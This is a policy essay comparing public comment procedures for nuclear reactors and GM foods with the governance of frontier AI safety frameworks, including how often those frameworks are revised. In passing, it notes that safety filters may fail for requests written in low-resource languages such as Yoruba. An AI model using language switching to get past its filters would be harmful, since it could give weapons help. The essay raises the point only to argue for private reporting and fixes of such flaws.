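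The scheme can still disappoint people who care most about a location. Some people who commented on the UK HPR1000 learned from its *Common comment themes* that the assessment did not cover siting or the proposal to build at Bradwell in Essex. A company can also limit the public's role by asking for a less thorough assessment. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*, the agency consults on its findings only if the assessment is thorough enough to end in a statement that the design is acceptable. Assessments of two small reactors ended in December 2025 and March 2026 without reaching that stage.

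For genetically modified foods, the European Commission sends scientific comments to EFSA, which checks whether they affect its opinion. Some consultations get no response, as in 2017, when the Commission received no public comments on a type of sugar beet. A right to comment is of little use if nobody has the time or knowledge to use it, which is one reason to have a public advocate who must comment.

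### A comment with no decision behind it

These schemes work without a site because each leads to an official decision. The NRC certifies the design or refuses, and the EU authorises the soybean or keeps it off the market. Officials therefore know what the comments are for, and commenters know when they have to submit them.

Most AI frameworks don't require an approval that a court could review. In the EU, the AI Office can demand changes, but a company doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model. If the company ignores a good comment, a court therefore has no approval to review. This makes the lack of a licence a bigger obstacle to open comment than the lack of a site.

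The closest thing to public rulemaking for AI frameworks was the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out what a company's framework should contain. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, who had registered in advance. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first, about four weeks on the second and less than three on the third. The final text appeared in July 2025, more than two months late.

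The drafts changed a good deal. The first included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and civil society groups objected. The chairs explained their main changes but, unlike the NRC with NuScale, did not publish an answer to each comment, so outsiders can't tell which arguments persuaded them.

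Some participants also had better access than others. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI developers had attended special workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission could defend the workshops because developers know what their own tests can measure, but a regulator that meets companies separately should at least publish what those companies asked for.

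No frontier developer appears to have held a formal comment period on its own framework. xAI came close in February 2025, when it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, published the final version in August and did not commit to answering comments in between. In May 2024, OpenAI asked for public feedback on the first version of its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and kept the form open for two weeks. That request did not cover its framework for dangerous capabilities.

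The British system suggests a modest improvement that doesn't depend on a licence. State laws already require contact channels. Legislators could add a numbered public log, a 30-day target for replies and a duty to send the log and the replies to the attorney general. The biologist would then get an answer about the English-only tests, and officials would see it, even if they had no power to order more tests.

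### Evidence that only some people can read

A dispute over a burger ingredient shows how secrecy can undermine a comment period. The protein soy leghemoglobin makes plant-based burgers look and taste more like meat. In November 2024 EFSA published its risk assessment of a version made with genetically modified yeast, with passages blacked out. Testbiotech's *EFSA is hiding data on genetically engineered burgers* says the hidden passages described exactly how the DNA had changed. The group, which had also challenged the modified soybeans, asked the European Commission to suspend the consultation until people could read the whole document.

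The European Commission (2025) refused, because the law requires EFSA to publish its opinion without confidential information. It extended the comment period from the usual 30 days to 42. It also admitted that it had not yet decided which information deserved protection, and promised to consult again if it found that EFSA should have disclosed more. In March 2025, four months after the consultation opened, it had still not decided. The Commission's comments page later listed a re-published version of the assessment, so the public did get another chance to comment.

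The Commission had let the time limit start running before settling what people could read. EFSA's newer procedure avoids this problem by opening a separate three-week consultation on the company's dossier only after officials have assessed the company's confidentiality claims (EFSA, 2022). An AI regulator should follow the same order, particularly since AI companies currently make the first decision about what to remove from their own documents.

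Some evidence has to stay secret even after a fair review. In American nuclear cases, a few outsiders can read such evidence under strict conditions. Recent NRC hearing notices have given a would-be intervenor 10 days to request sensitive documents, and the staff another 10 to decide whether she is likely to have standing and needs them. If they agree, she signs a non-disclosure agreement and has at least 25 days after receiving the documents to write contentions based on them. To see details of a plant's defenses against attack, she must also pass a background check that includes fingerprinting.

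San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, used an earlier form of this access against the Diablo Canyon plant. An NRC appeal board let the group's representatives read the relevant parts of the security plan after they swore not to reveal them. The board heard the evidence in private in 1980 and ruled the next year that the plan met the requirements. The group lost, but it had been able to question the security plan without making it public.

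The same group did worse in a later case about a terrorist attack on Diablo Canyon's used fuel. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of such an attack. The agency's staff then wrote an analysis that relied partly on secret material. The group asked for a closed hearing to challenge the analysis, the commissioners refused, and the court upheld the refusal in 2011. Objectors can therefore rely on controlled access only if the law says when they are entitled to it.

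Much of a frontier AI framework needs no protection. The table shows one way to divide the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | Who could read it |
|---|---|
| Danger thresholds, promised safeguards, types of test and languages covered | Everyone |
| Number of test requests and how many got past the filters | Everyone, once the company has fixed any serious weakness |
| The requests that got through, and the model's answers about weapons | An advocate's or objector's specialists, after a background check |
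| How the company protects the model from thieves | The regulator and a few cleared security specialists, in a closed session |
| Trade secrets about training | Parties to the dispute who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

The biologist needs only the first row to make her objection. She can argue, without reading any dangerous requests, that a company should test in Yoruba. If the company replied that its Yoruba tests had gone well, she would need the second row. She, or an expert acting for her, would need to see the test requests only if she doubted that they were realistic.

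Comments can also be dangerous. If the woman in Lagos discovers that the filters fail in Yoruba and posts her evidence on a public website, she also tells anyone looking for help with a weapon which language to use. The NRC warned people commenting on its hearing proposal in March 2026 that it would display every comment without redactions. An AI regulator couldn't safely make that promise. It would need a private channel for reports of weaknesses and a deadline for the company to fix them, after which it could publish the reports. Software security researchers already work this way, and often give a company 90 days.

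When a board accepts a plan in closed session for reasons it may not publish, everyone else has to trust the few outsiders who were in the room. Better procedures can't remove this problem, but the board could reduce it by letting those outsiders state publicly whether they agreed, without saying why.

### Five versions in 134 days

Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect from 24 February to 8 July 2026, about 34 days apart on average. Companies also release models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and, in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex.

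| | Time |
|---|---|
| NRC contested case, standard or focused track | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| NRC contested case, expedited track | Under 6 months |
| Comment period on the NuScale design | 105 days |
| Average gap between versions of Claude Opus, May 2025 to February 2026 | 86 days |
| Average gap between the four OpenAI models above | 61 days |
| Average gap between versions of Anthropic's policy, February to July 2026 | 34 days |
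| EU comment period on a modified food | 30 days |

The hearing times are the NRC's estimates for its November 2026 rule, as reported by the National Law Review. At the rates in the table, OpenAI would release at least five models while a board worked through one standard case, and Anthropic would revise its policy about ten times. Anthropic may not keep revising as often as it did that spring, but even one revision could make an objection out of date.

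Comment periods are much closer than hearings to the speed of AI companies, but regulators are often slow to respond to the comments. The NRC gave the public 30 days to comment on its proposal to speed up hearings, then took another seven months to publish the final rule. For NuScale, 15 months passed between the close of comments and the final rule. For open comment to keep pace with AI, a law would need to set a deadline for the reply as well as for the comments.

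If Anthropic had published its February 2026 rewrite as a draft on the day it actually took effect, a 60-day comment period and 30 days to respond would have delayed the new text by 90 days. The 30 days is the target for British reactor companies.

| Date in 2026 | With a comment period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes a draft, and the old policy stays in force | The new policy takes effect |
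| 25 April | Comments close | The new policy has been in force for 60 days |
| 25 May | Anthropic publishes its answers and the final policy takes effect | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel weapons during May |
| 8 July | The final policy has been in force for 44 days | A fifth version takes effect |

The comment period would have delayed the new policy by 90 days, but not necessarily any models, because the company could have kept releasing them under the old policy. During the 90 days, outsiders could have questioned its reasons for dropping its promise to limit its own models' risk regardless of what its rivals did.

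Anthropic could reasonably object that it would have been stuck with rules it no longer thought sensible. It might also have read every comment and still adopted the same text. But outside experts could have tested its argument against pausing unilaterally, and the company would have had to reply in public before acting on that argument.

Applying the full procedure to every edit would not work. If the five versions had each been held for 90 days, one after another, the last would have taken effect on 20 May 2027, more than ten months late. By then, the comments on it would have concerned a framework written for much older models.

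### Keeping comments from holding up a release

American agencies have a quicker method for changes they expect nobody to oppose. In 2025 the NRC published one such rule, to take effect on 15 September, and invited comments until 1 August. If it received a significant objection, it would withdraw the rule and answer the comments before trying again. AI companies could handle corrections and small clarifications this way, perhaps with a 30-day wait. Only material changes to a framework, which California already distinguishes from minor ones, would need the full 60 days.

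The company would have a reason to describe every change as minor, so a regulator would need the power to reject that description. The regulator would also have to review changes together, since a company could weaken a threshold in several small steps. Stricter safeguards should take effect at once, with comments afterwards, because a 60-day wait would leave problems such as a faulty filter unfixed. Some revisions, such as Anthropic's in February, tighten some commitments and loosen others. In those cases, the regulator could let the company adopt only the stricter parts immediately.

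Taking comments on the framework rather than on each model would save the most time, much as certifying a reactor design once does. However, the biologist found the English-only tests in a report about one model, and the framework might have said only that the company would test its filters. If she could comment only on the framework, she would have to notice that this commitment was too vague before seeing how the company interpreted it.

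Legislators could attach a comment period to the yearly review of frameworks that state laws already require. This would give members of the public another chance to comment, and campaign groups could plan for it, which they can't do when revisions appear without warning. But commenters might have to wait almost a year, and at OpenAI's recent pace the company would have released about six models by then.

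Review after release fits her complaint better. The company publishes its report and releases the model on the same day, people have 30 days to comment, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the filters turn out to be weak in Yoruba, the company can change them while the model is in use. This doesn't delay the release, but anyone who wanted to exploit the weakness would have up to 60 days to do so, or longer if the company disputed the problem.

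Taking comments after release doesn't work for models that people can download and run on their own computers. Once thousands of people have a copy, the developer can't add a filter or take the model back. Legislators who relied on later comments for most models would need an earlier comment period for downloadable ones above a danger threshold. The developer would have to publish its test report, though not the model, at least 60 days before release. At the pace OpenAI kept up until February 2026, a developer would bring out its next model in about that time, so companies that give their models away would have the strongest reason to oppose the rule.
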